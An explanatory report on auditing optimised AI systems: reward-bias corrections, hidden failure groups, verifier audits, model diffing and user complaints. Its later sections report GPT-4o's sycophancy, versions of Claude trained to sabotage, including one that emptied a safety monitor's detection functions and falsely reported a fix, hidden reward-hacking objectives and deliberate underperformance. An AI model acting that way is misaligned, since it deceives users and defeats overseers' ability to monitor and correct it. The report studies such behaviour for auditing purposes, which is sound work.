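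The table differs from the published proof in one detail. In the published proof, length and confidence have a correlation of +0.5 in the middle two rows, so confidence falls by 0.5 instead of rising. The proof works equally well either way, but in the published version the correction reduces the system's excess confidence as well as its excess length. Under the classification, this still counts as the bias having moved, because any change in another spurious feature counts, in either direction. An auditor should check the direction of the change before concluding that one bias has replaced another.

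Theorem 3.9 proves that these four cases can happen, but not how often they do. It applies to someone who corrects a reward and then checks the correction on a fixed set of answers from elsewhere, but not to an auditor who samples the deployed system, because the four systems in the table behave differently and their outputs would show it.

If the audit set consists of the reference model's outputs, an auditor can sometimes predict the effects of training by giving more weight to outputs with higher rewards. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this is unreliable when the trained system often produces outputs that the reference model rarely produces. If the reference model gives a certain type of answer once in 10,000 attempts, an audit set of 1,000 outputs has only about a 10% chance of including one, even if the trained system gives that type of answer half the time.

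Rankings also don't reflect the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves the rankings unchanged but halves the relative strength of the drift penalty, so training pushes the system further from its starting point. Correcting a reward usually changes its scale too, so a system can behave differently after a correction even if the reward model still ranks every pair of answers in the same order.

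The choice of audit set can also change the correction. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward that did not rise linearly with length. With one audit set, the estimate of g was 1.0, so the correction removed a reward for length and true quality fell. With another, the estimate was −1.4, so the correction added a reward for length and true quality rose.

### What on-policy outputs add

Theorem 3.10, by contrast, shows that an auditor can identify the outcome by also examining *on-policy outputs*, the answers that the trained systems produce. The auditor has to measure true quality and every other spurious feature in answers from both the system trained on the original reward and the one trained on the corrected reward.

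The proof is short because Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by exactly these changes. Getting the measurements is difficult. Someone has to judge the true quality of the new answers, which may require the expensive expert review that the developer was trying to avoid. The auditor also needs a complete list of spurious features. If the list includes only length, confidence and flattery, the audit can rule out a move to confidence or flattery, but not to needless technical language, for example.

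The theorem also works with averages, which can hide a change. Suppose a model becomes more confident when it is wrong and less confident when it is right. Its average confidence may stay the same, even though it is now much less useful. The usual way to detect this is to measure the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random good case scores higher than a random bad one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

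For confidence, the good cases are right answers and the bad cases are wrong answers. Suppose a model gives two right answers with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and two wrong answers with confidences of 0.85 and 0.6. In three of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has the higher confidence, so the AUC is 0.75.

### A length penalty that cost accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested their argument by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They subtracted λ points from each answer's reward for every 100 tokens. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and repeated the training with four random seeds for each value.

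They then measured the trained models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the models have to answer in their own words.

| Measurement | Without the penalty | With the strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on MMLU | No change | No change |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
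| AUC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

With the penalty, the model's answers were 17% shorter and its MMLU results were as good as before, but it got about a quarter fewer trivia questions right, and its stated confidence became a worse guide to which answers to trust. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed both problems and called the penalty a success.

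The models trained without the penalty kept their original confidence and trivia accuracy, so the damage came from the penalty rather than the rest of the training. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure moved from length to confidence. A simpler explanation may be that a model that has to be brief saves space by dropping phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" and by no longer thinking through a question before answering it. That would raise its confidence and lower its accuracy even if the reward model didn't favour confident answers. The results fit either explanation, and they come from one small model and one reward model.

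The researchers had also looked for signs that a length penalty might encourage flattery. They analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit and whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty might be expected to make a model more flattering. In the training experiment, however, the measure of flattery did not change significantly. Auditors can therefore use correlations in existing answers to help choose which features to track, but they still have to measure those features after training.

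### Published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections on five reward models, using best-of-N selection instead of training. One correction looked excellent when they pooled the answers to all requests, with the average strength of the correlation between reward and length falling from 0.316 to 0.037.

Best-of-N, however, chooses between answers to the same request, and a correlation near zero across all requests can hide a strong preference within each one. Suppose an easy question has answers of 100 and 200 words with rewards of 2 and 1, and a hard question has answers of 300 and 400 words with rewards of 2.5 and 1.5. Across all four answers, the correlation between length and reward is exactly zero. But the shorter answer to each question has the higher reward, so best-of-N selects it both times.

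Something similar happened in the re-test. On a set of general requests, four of the five reward models ended up favouring shorter answers to the same request, and in three of those the new bias was stronger than the original one. On school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers, four of them more strongly than before. Quality on the general requests, measured by how often judges preferred the selected answers, got worse in two cases and better in two others. Accuracy in mathematics fell by 3.6 points in one case.

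Their survey of 30 published works on correcting such biases found that none had enough evidence to certify a success. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, although for two of these the fall appeared only in the new tests. One of those two was an earlier method by Fein, Lamparth and others, which still improved quality for four of the five reward models. Another 12 measured the optimised system's outputs and reported better quality, but did not report what happened to a stated list of other features. The remaining 13 did not measure the change in true quality on those outputs.

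The 30 corrections did not necessarily fail. The 12 with better quality may all have succeeded without side effects, or some may have made answers more overconfident. Nobody can tell, because confidence in the optimised system's outputs was not measured for any of the 30. Lamparth and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a correction test it on at least two unrelated reference models and report changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness.

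### When measured quantities are enough

Measured quantities can stand in for target quality if optimisation affects target quality only through them. In *When Proxy Metrics Break*, Mårten Schultzberg, a data scientist at Spotify, gives the example of a music streaming company that wants users to stay for years but can quickly measure only how many songs they like. The number of likes is a useful sign if it rises because recommendations have improved, but making the "like" button bigger would also raise it, without giving anyone a reason to stay.

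Schultzberg recalls experiments in which the quick measure rose by 20% while the long-term one barely moved. He gives no data, and his post is on the website of an experimentation product that Spotify sells, but his reasoning is the same as Prentice's.

The relationship between liking songs and staying with the service also has to hold at the levels that optimisation reaches. Liking songs might make users more likely to stay, but only for the first few hundred songs. If the company pushes people to like songs they don't care for, their libraries fill with clutter and they may leave sooner. Past data rarely show whether this will happen, because few users had liked that many songs before optimisation.

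Auditors should measure the system that people will use, on the kinds of requests those people will make. D'Amour and colleagues' results are a reason not to reuse an audit of an earlier training run, and Theorem 3.9 is a reason not to rely on answers that another model wrote.

Finally, auditing the measured quantities is enough only if every important quality is either measured or prevented from falling. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on missing attributes describes the extreme case, in which unlimited optimisation drives every unmeasured quality that is free to fall to its minimum. Engineers can meet this condition by measuring every important quality or by preventing the unmeasured ones from falling. For example, if a coding agent can reach the customer database only through a library that always keeps names separate from commands, it can't create the security hole in the customer-lookup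 program, whatever its training rewards. The auditor can then check the library once instead of reading every program for that fault.

Nobody can confirm these conditions from the measured quantities alone. Someone has to observe the real outcome at least sometimes, though not for every output or version. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* emphasises trial-level evidence on whether treatments that improved the surrogate more also improved survival more. An auditor could make the same comparison across a developer's past training runs. If the runs that raised test scores most also improved security most, the tests have a good record for that kind of training. This record can go out of date, because test scores may stop indicating security as the system improves.

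Spotify often checks more directly by giving the new version to 90% of users after an experiment and leaving 10% on the old one for several weeks. It then compares what share of each group still uses the service after, for example, six weeks. A developer could similarly keep some customers on the previous coding agent and compare how many security faults each group reports. This works for faults that people notice within that time, but a security hole that no attacker has found yet would not appear in either group's reports.

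An auditor needs fewer assumptions to draw a conclusion from a bad result than from a good one. If a test correctly shows that the agent's program returns the wrong customer, the auditor has found a fault, regardless of the qualities that nobody measured. Measured quantities can therefore be enough to reject a system even when they aren't enough to approve it.

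## Why can an audit score become less informative as the system improves?

An audit score is usually an average over many outputs, and very different sets of results can have the same average. Optimisation removes some kinds of failure much faster than others, so the remaining failures may be quite unlike the ones auditors had in mind when they chose the score. A score that was a good guide before training can therefore be a poor one afterwards, even though it is calculated the same way.

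### Averages that hide a group

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to find collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Some of the patients already have a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The developer trains the system further, with these invented results:

| Patients with a collapsed lung | Number | Found before training | Found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 800 | 640 (80%) | 760 (95%) |
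| Without a chest drain | 200 | 160 (80%) | 120 (60%) |
| All | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 880 (88%) |

The overall detection rate rises by 8 points, but the system now misses 80 untreated patients instead of 40.

The example is based on a real system. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *hidden stratification* for data that contain unrecognised groups of cases, which can affect how well a model performs. A radiologist reviewed an existing X-ray model's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The team then labelled the test images and measured the model's AUC, which reflects how well it ranks diseased scans above disease-free ones. The AUC was 0.94 with a drain, 0.77 without one and 0.87 overall.

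About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, so the average mostly reflected how well the model did on that group. It did worst on the patients without drains, who needed it most because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal, whereas a treated one is usually harmless. The study measured the model only once, so it shows a gap between groups but not a decline during training.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried two other ways to find hidden groups. One was to list the groups in advance and label them. This showed that a model that detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall detected only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 38 of the 643 fractures. The other was to have software sort the images into clusters. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in a high-error cluster showed drains, compared with 84% in a low-error one. Clustering failed to separate the known groups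 in a set of bone and joint X-rays.

Later research suggests that the groups hospitals record are often the wrong ones to check. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect enlarged hearts, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. The model was 87% accurate overall. When they grouped the images by recorded facts such as age, sex and other diagnoses, accuracy ranged from about 80% to 95%. Clustering software found 15 groups with accuracies from 61% to 92%. In the worst group, the model classified nearly every heart as enlarged, so it caught 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 2% of the others. The recorded data didn't clearly explain several of the groups. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise warns that important failures don't always match the information developers have.

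The 87% is also misleading for a simpler reason. Most of the X-rays showed normal hearts, which the model usually classified correctly, but it detected only 47% of the enlarged ones.

Auditors can't check only the cases that people find difficult, because a system may do worse on the easier ones. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* reports separate results for chest X-rays with and without medical devices. Human readers working alone found 78.4% of cloudy areas in the lungs when a device was visible and 90.2% when none was. Software tuned to miss as little as possible found 100% with a device and 96.7% without one, so it did worse on the X-rays that people found easier.

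### A higher average with more damaged answers

An average score can also hide worse performance on individual questions. *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that judge debates. Two larger models argue about the answer to a question, and a smaller model learns from the transcripts to judge better.

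The researchers trained one version of the judge on honest debates. They trained a second version on debates in which one debater still defended the right answer but chose arguments to mislead the judge about another, hidden question on the same story. In one example, the debate is about what a character did not receive in the post, and the hidden question is which day a parcel arrived. Neither version's training score included the hidden questions.

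For each hidden question, Wang and colleagues compared the judge with its reference model:

damage = (P_before − P_after) / (gain on the debated question)

P is the probability that the judge gives to the correct answer to the hidden question, and the gain is the rise in the probability it gives to the correct answer to the debated question. Another model reworded each hidden question 100 times. Any wording for which the damage exceeded a fixed threshold was a *counterexample* to the claim that training had done no harm.

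For a judge with 20 billion parameters, 90 of the 222 hidden questions about stories had a counterexample after honest debates, and 103 had one after manipulated debates. But the judge answered more of the hidden questions correctly after the manipulated debates. Someone who chose between the two versions by average accuracy would have picked the one with counterexamples on more questions.

The difference of 13 questions is weak evidence by itself. It would be only about 1.25 standard errors if the two versions had answered separate samples of questions. They answered the same questions, so a paired comparison might be more decisive, but the paper gives only the totals. However, the manipulated version had more counterexamples for all three judge models on both sets of questions, which supports the study's finding. On the second set, 101 pairs of science questions, the manipulated version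 had 40 counterexamples with the 20-billion-parameter judge and the other version had 35. The manipulated version was also less accurate on that set for two of the three models, so an ordinary accuracy test would have detected a problem in those cases too.

The damage formula may also exaggerate the difference. It divides by the gain on the debated question, so a version that gained less from the debates gets a higher damage score for the same fall on a hidden question. The Llama judge's average probability for the correct debated answer rose from 0.52 to 0.88 after honest debates but only to 0.82 after manipulated ones. At those averages, a 10-point fall would score 0.28 in the honest version and 0.34 in the manipulated one.

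I find the results for the honest version more instructive. The 20-billion-parameter judge's average probability for the correct hidden answer hardly changed (0.583 before training and 0.585 after), but 90 questions had at least one wording on which the judge became substantially worse. The average can therefore stay steady while the judge gets worse on particular wordings of many questions. This doesn't mean the honest training failed, because a search for the worst of 100 wordings will find some drops in almost any retrained model.

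### When a nearly perfect check looks useless

Many AI systems must meet several requirements at once, and developers may build a separate check for each. To audit a check, they might test whether it gives higher scores to outputs that succeed overall than to outputs that fail. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, show that the result can fall towards chance because the system has improved, even if the check is perfect.

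In one experiment, a language model was trained to solve school maths problems. An attempt succeeded only if the answer was correct and in a box, as the format required. One check scored only the format. Training raised the share of successful attempts from 0.302 to 0.647, but the format check's AUC for predicting overall success fell from 0.919 to 0.506, about the same as guessing.

The published rates imply roughly these numbers for every 1,000 answers:

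| Type of answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right and boxed (success) | 302 | 647 |
| Wrong but boxed | 118 | 333 |
| Not boxed | 580 | 20 |

Before training, most failures lacked a boxed answer, so the format check could identify them. After training, nearly all the failures were wrong answers in boxes, which a format check isn't supposed to detect. The model had improved much more at formatting than at maths. The share of right answers, boxed or not, rose only from 60% to 65%.

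The AUC depends on the mixture of failures:

AUC = (1 − q) × own + q × cross

Here q is the share of failures that already meet the check's condition, in this case by having a box. "Own" is the AUC when the check compares successes with failures that break its condition, and "cross" is the AUC when it compares successes with failures that meet it. The formula holds because a randomly chosen failure meets the condition with probability q. Cieślak and Łubiński calculate q for each problem and then average, so their values differ slightly from the ones implied by the table:

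| | q | Own | Cross | AUC from the formula | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.16 | 0.997 | 0.507 | 0.84 × 0.997 + 0.16 × 0.507 = 0.919 | 0.919 |
| After training | 0.96 | 0.995 | 0.489 | 0.04 × 0.995 + 0.96 × 0.489 = 0.509 | 0.506 |

The check was still almost perfect at its own task, but that task now made up only 4% of the audit. Even a perfect format check would score little higher. Its own AUC would be 1, but its cross AUC would be 0.5 because all boxed answers would tie. Its total would therefore be 1 − q/2, or 0.52 when q is 0.96.

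The same thing happened when language models designed engine parts that had to be printable and have the right mass. The share of designs that succeeded rose from 2.6% to 9.5%, while the AUC of the printability check fell from 0.80 to 0.51.

An auditor who knows only the total AUC, A, and the share q can still bound the check's own AUC. It must lie between (A − q)/(1 − q) and A/(1 − q), and also between 0 and 1. For the maths model before training, this gives a range of 0.90 to 1. After training, the range is 0 to 1, so the auditor can't distinguish a perfect format check from one that ranks every unboxed answer above every success. The bounds give no information whenever q is at least as large as both A and 1 − A.

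A low AUC can also indicate a real fault in the check. In another experiment, a design generator learned to exploit the engine check. The check gave the generator's designs a 0.9999 probability of being feasible, but only 1.8% were. An auditor who sees a falling AUC therefore needs to investigate before deciding whether the check is at fault.

### When the worse check gets the higher score

The problem gets worse if developers use the audit to choose between checks. Suppose a program succeeds only if it is secure and does its job. Check A always scores secure programs higher than insecure ones (own AUC 1.0) but ignores whether they work (cross AUC 0.5). Check B is worse at finding security holes (own AUC 0.8) but tends to give lower scores to programs that don't work (cross AUC 0.7).

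| Share of failures that are secure (q) | Audit score of check A | Audit score of check B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

As the coding agent learns to write secure programs, more of its failures are secure programs that don't work, and B overtakes A. In general, the worse check gets the higher score once q passes

q* = own advantage / (own advantage + cross advantage)

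The own advantage is how much higher the better check's own AUC is than the worse check's, and the cross advantage is how much higher the worse check's cross AUC is than the better check's. Both are 0.2 in this example, so q* is 0.5. Cieślak and Łubiński also prove that a predictor of overall success gets the highest possible score, though it may not be the best check of any single requirement.

This reversal was small in the engine experiment. With q at 0.970 and a threshold of 0.64, a perfect printability check scored 0.515 and an imperfect one scored 0.532. The reversal was much larger in a test on short texts that people had labelled for emotions. A check for annoyance had an AUC of 0.679 on its own task, and a version that also responded to gratitude had 0.570. The audit counted a text as a success if it contained neither emotion, and it scored the original check 0.442 and the altered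 one 0.681. The researchers chose this pair of emotions after seeing the data, so the test shows that a large reversal can occur but not how often. No reversal occurred in the maths experiment, where the learned check's cross AUC was below 0.5.

Even a good predictor of overall success may be less useful for choosing a design than separate checks. When the engine researchers used such a predictor to pick the best of several designs, it achieved only 49–60% of the possible improvement over a random pick. Checking printability first and then mass achieved 90–94%. Separate checks may not always have such a large advantage, because the mass check estimated how far each design was from the target and so provided more detailed information than the overall predictor.

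### What happens when developers retrain the check

A developer who sees a check's score fall may retrain it on the system's latest outputs. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this with language models that designed programs for processing heart signals. The check predicted whether a design stayed within limits on memory, processing and delay. The original check was essentially perfect on designs from before the models' training.

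The researchers retrained it in three ways. They used new designs labelled by overall success, new designs labelled correctly for the limits, or the correctly labelled new designs plus an equal number of old ones. The results below are for designs from Llama and a check made of decision trees, the setting in which correct labels helped least:

| Version of the check | AUC for the limits, original designs | AUC for the limits, designs from another model | Chosen designs that broke the limits |
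|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 1.000 | 15.1% |
| Retrained on overall success | 0.567 | 0.493 | 20.6% |
| Retrained with correct labels | 0.765 | 0.775 | 17.7% |
| Retrained with correct labels and old designs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 15.1% |

About 15% of choices broke the limits even with a perfect check, because some sets of 16 candidates contained no valid design.

The damage had two causes. First, labels for overall success trained the check to detect designs that processed the signal well, whether or not they stayed within the limits. Correct labels removed this problem. Second, the trained Llama models produced hardly any designs that broke the limits, so the new data contained little information about where the limits were. Adding old designs supplied the missing examples of failure. In the other three settings, which used designs from another model family or a small neural network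 as the check, labels for overall success also did harm, but correct labels alone kept the AUC at 0.994 or above.

Retraining on labels for overall success didn't reliably restore the audit score either. It raised the score in two settings and lowered it in two. The researchers also calculated the effect of retraining this way whenever the score fell by 0.05. This rule would replace the check in all four settings, although every original check still had a perfect AUC of 1.000 for the limits. On average, the AUC would fall to 0.719, and the share of choices that broke the limits would rise from 14.8% to 17.9%. A rule based on the check's own failures would keep all four original checks.

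The formula for the AUC is exact, so it applies to models of any size if someone scores a check of one requirement against overall success. The retraining results are much narrower because they come from one task, small conventional classifiers and limits that a program can measure exactly. Cieślak and Łubiński did not retrain a large language model as a check or feed a retrained check back into further training, and they don't claim that any developer uses this exact procedure. They cite measurements by Tyagi and colleagues on large language models, in which 17–26% of the scoring criteria were *saturated*, meaning the model now met them almost every time. The conditions for the problem therefore exist in larger systems, but nobody has yet shown that they cause the same damage there.

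### Testing each check on its own kind of failure

Auditors can fix this by testing each check on outputs that break the condition it is meant to check. For the coding agent, an auditor would run a security check on programs with known security holes and see whether they score lower than secure, working programs. If the latest agent rarely writes insecure programs, the auditor needs some saved from earlier versions. Collecting them by random sampling is slow, because when q is 0.96, only about four in a hundred failures break the check's condition.

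The emotion experiment suggests that the stock should contain the kinds of failure the audit is meant to detect, not just more data. With only eight annoyed texts to learn from, the annoyance check had an AUC of 0.545. Adding 80 random texts barely helped, but adding 80 annoyed texts raised the AUC to 0.606. With all the available examples, it reached 0.679.

Sometimes an auditor knows how many failures in a batch break the condition, but not which ones. Two batches with different known shares, q₁ and q₂, are then enough to recover the check's own AUC from the two totals, A₁ and A₂:

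own = (q₂A₁ − q₁A₂) / (q₂ − q₁)

With the maths model's values after training, batches with shares of 0.2 and 0.8 would have totals of 0.894 and 0.590, from which the formula recovers 0.995. The batches must differ only in their mixture of failures for the formula to work. Outputs from two versions of a model usually won't meet this condition, because the check may detect one version's failures more reliably than the other's.

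Lamparth and colleagues found that a fixed audit set can't certify a newly trained system, so the auditor needs fresh outputs to measure how often the current agent writes insecure programs. But if the security check passes every fresh program, the agent may be very safe or the check may have stopped working. The auditor therefore also needs to keep old failures, to test whether the check still detects them.

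A stock of failures can also go out of date. In the heart-signal experiment, the check retrained with old designs still worked on designs from a model it had never seen, but the memory limit was the same for every model. Security holes vary more, so the auditor has to add new kinds to the stock as people discover them.

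## How can an auditor find losses that nobody thought to measure?

An auditor can collect old failures only after somebody has found them. The auditor can use the properties that put a quality at risk to draw up a starting list, but a system can also lose a quality that isn't on the list, or a listed one that has no test. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025, and it later published two accounts of which checks missed the fault and which picked up signs of it.

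### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update released on 24 and 25 April made GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. To see how harmless changes can add up, suppose the main reward takes 3 points off a flattering answer and each of two changes adds 2 points. Either change alone leaves the flattering answer with a net penalty of 1 point, but both together give it a net reward of 1 point.

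The new model generally did well on OpenAI's fixed tests, including those for behaviour. The results of an A/B test also looked good. In that test, a small group of users tried the new version while the company tracked their ratings, preferences and usage. But OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, and some of them said this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly named sycophancy.

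OpenAI's published principles for model behaviour discourage sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o, but none of the tests required for release measured it. The A/B test was a poor substitute because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which were also part of the new reward.

OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and now says that was the wrong decision. After monitoring the update for two days, the company was convinced there was a problem. It changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

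The shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In it, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to let more users test models before release. In the longer account, OpenAI also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or personality, even if the only evidence was staff judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy and planned a trial phase for volunteers in some cases.

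OpenAI does not report the test scores or how often its staff had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Without the second figure, nobody can tell how much weight their unease deserved. But staff could have investigated it before deciding whether to release the update, by writing fifty messages in which a user proposes something foolish and comparing how the old and new versions replied.

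### Reading whole transcripts

A transcript is the full record of a conversation or task, including any commands the model ran. Someone who reads transcripts can notice a fault that no score measures, as OpenAI's staff nearly did. The difficulty is choosing which of several thousand transcripts to read.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested how much a human reader adds to automatic scores. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, but did not train them to hide it. Two other versions had no sabotage training. Petri, an automated tool that holds test conversations with a model, produced about 2,100 transcripts, scored them and wrote summary reports. Bowman had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs.

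He classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, although its notes on individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage. The averages hid this evidence because they combined those transcripts with thousands of others.

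Bowman found the other two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Scores for "unprompted bizarre behaviour" were useful, even though that category has no particular connection with sabotage. In one transcript, an engineer asked the model to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model made the monitor's detection functions return empty lists, then reported that it had fixed the fault. A test that checked only for crashes would have passed this repair.

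The choice of reference model also mattered. All five versions behaved worse overall than the Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic sells, which made the three saboteurs harder to pick out. With the commercial version as the reference, all five scores would have stood out, including those of the two harmless versions.

Bowman knew he was looking for sabotage, which is easier than looking for anything that might have got worse. Two harmless models also provide little evidence about false alarms, since a method that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time. Readers find only the problems they can recognise, so someone who knows nothing about security could miss the hole in the customer-lookup program.

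### Comparing the optimised model with its reference model

Reading one model's transcripts shows how it behaves, but not which habits are new. An auditor can give the same requests to the optimised model and its reference model, then look for differences that recur. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, describe a way to automate this:

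1. Both models answer 1,000 requests from real conversations with chatbots.
2. A language model describes how each pair of answers differs.
3. Software groups similar descriptions, and a language model sums up each group in one sentence, such as "the new version uses more tables".
4. A language model acting as judge checks each sentence on 500 new requests.

The last step produces two numbers. *Frequency* is the share of answer pairs in which the judge sees the described behaviour, and *accuracy* is how often, in those pairs, the behaviour is stronger in the model named in the sentence. When Kempf and colleagues tested a model trained on risky financial advice, the sentence about harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%, or about 17 pairs in 500. An average score could hide behaviour that appears in so few pairs.

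They also compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found changes that Google had not documented. For instance, the share of answers containing a table rose from 0.7% in the stable version to 13.9% in a preview. Whether this is a loss depends on what users want, so someone has to judge each difference the method finds.

The method failed to find the trait planted in one model, which had been trained to assume its users were women. The model never openly expressed this assumption in its answers to the 1,000 requests, few of which gave it an opportunity to. But the comparison did show that the model's answers had become shorter, less detailed and more prone to invented facts. This is encouraging for an auditor looking for hidden losses, because the method found damage that the trainers hadn't intended.

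With enough comparisons, some differences will appear by chance. If an auditor tests 135 statements about how two identical models differ and accepts each one that passes a 5% significance test, about seven false statements will get through. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers on one topic and writes a statement about how the two models differ. Another language model then uses the statement to guess which model wrote each new answer in a set. The researchers accept the statement only if the guesses are accurate enough to pass a test that limits the expected share of false statements among those accepted to 5%.

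In a trial with 36 planted personalities and four runs of each, every run produced at least one accepted statement that described the planted personality. This standard is generous because each run had about 35 chances to meet it, but on average 65% of the topics revealed the personality.

Pope and colleagues then examined three real modifications of language models. The table shows how many statements they accepted with each set of prompts, averaged over three runs:

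| Modification | Personality and values (135 statements) | Descriptions of people and groups (50) | Common misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

One of the edits concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, and the edited model drifted into Albanian and Soviet politics when asked about entertainers. It was also more willing to justify harm or deception. A conventional test that recorded only "yes" or "no" answers had shown almost no change in its personality.

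The last row shows that what an auditor finds depends heavily on the prompts. An auditor who asked only about personality would have found nothing wrong with the model that had forgotten Harry Potter. But when completing sentences about people, it left more blanks and made more mistakes than the original model. The effect was mild, and even the best accepted statement distinguished the two models with an AUC of only 0.644.

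The zero in that row is also some evidence that the method doesn't invent differences. Auditors can measure false alarms more directly by comparing the reference model with itself, since every difference they accept must then be false. The method will probably miss rare faults, because it works on typical answers. A comparison of coding agents might reveal that the trained agent pastes names into database commands more often, but only if enough of the tasks involve a database and the model describing the differences flags this difference as important.

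Some researchers compare the models' internal activity instead of their answers. This might reveal a trait that the answers rarely show, such as the assumption about users' gender. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents one such method as a first step towards finding "unknown unknowns". Researchers then have to confirm what it finds by other means.

### Complaints from users

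Users try a system on far more tasks than any auditor can, and some of them report what goes wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that the company's evaluations missed and user complaints helped to expose. The faults came from the infrastructure that runs Claude, not from training on a score, but they show how well complaints work for finding problems.

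The first fault began on 5 August 2025 and sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. A second fault put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A third sometimes made the software drop the most probable next word.

Complaints started in early August, but Anthropic didn't investigate until late in the month because the early reports looked like ordinary variation. To see why, suppose users complain about 2% of normal answers and 20% of faulty ones. If 0.8% of answers are faulty, the overall complaint rate rises only from 2% to 2.1%. If 16% are faulty, it rises to 4.9%.

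The faults also had different symptoms and affected different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and decided to run them continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

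A second episode was closer to hidden degradation. In April 2026, Anthropic instructed Claude Code, its coding agent, to limit final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that engineers later removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did, using a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop in quality, and Anthropic withdrew the limit four days after introducing it. The limit resembles Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty, but it was imposed by an instruction rather than through training.

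Users had begun complaining in early March, long before the length limit existed. The other two causes were a lower default for how long the model thinks and a bug that made it forget its earlier reasoning. The complaints therefore didn't identify the length limit, but they prompted the search that found it.

Complaints can't reveal a fault that users don't notice or have no reason to report. Pandey describes an automated approval system that fell back on old or incomplete data whenever another service was slow. It approved some requests that it should have refused, and its logs showed no failures. Applicants who benefit from these mistakes are unlikely to complain. The operators found the problem by checking whether unusual decisions coincided with slow periods. An auditor can do the same check without reports from users.

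### Automated auditing agents

An auditing agent is a language model that investigates another model by talking to it and using the replies to decide what to try next. Anthropic's tool Petri uses such an agent to turn short written instructions, such as a request to check whether the model would help conceal fraud, into conversations of several turns. A second version, released in January 2026, added 70 scenarios and was designed to make the tests more realistic. Anthropic had also released Bloom, which builds a set of tests for a behaviour that the auditor names, so Bloom is more useful for measuring a loss once somebody has found it.

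Researchers evaluate auditing methods with *auditing games*, in which they plant a behaviour in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. In a 2025 game, Marks and colleagues gave a model an objective related to reward hacking and trained it to hide that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered it. In a later game by Taylor and colleagues, auditors with access only to the models' outputs could not identify the models that deliberately underperformed.

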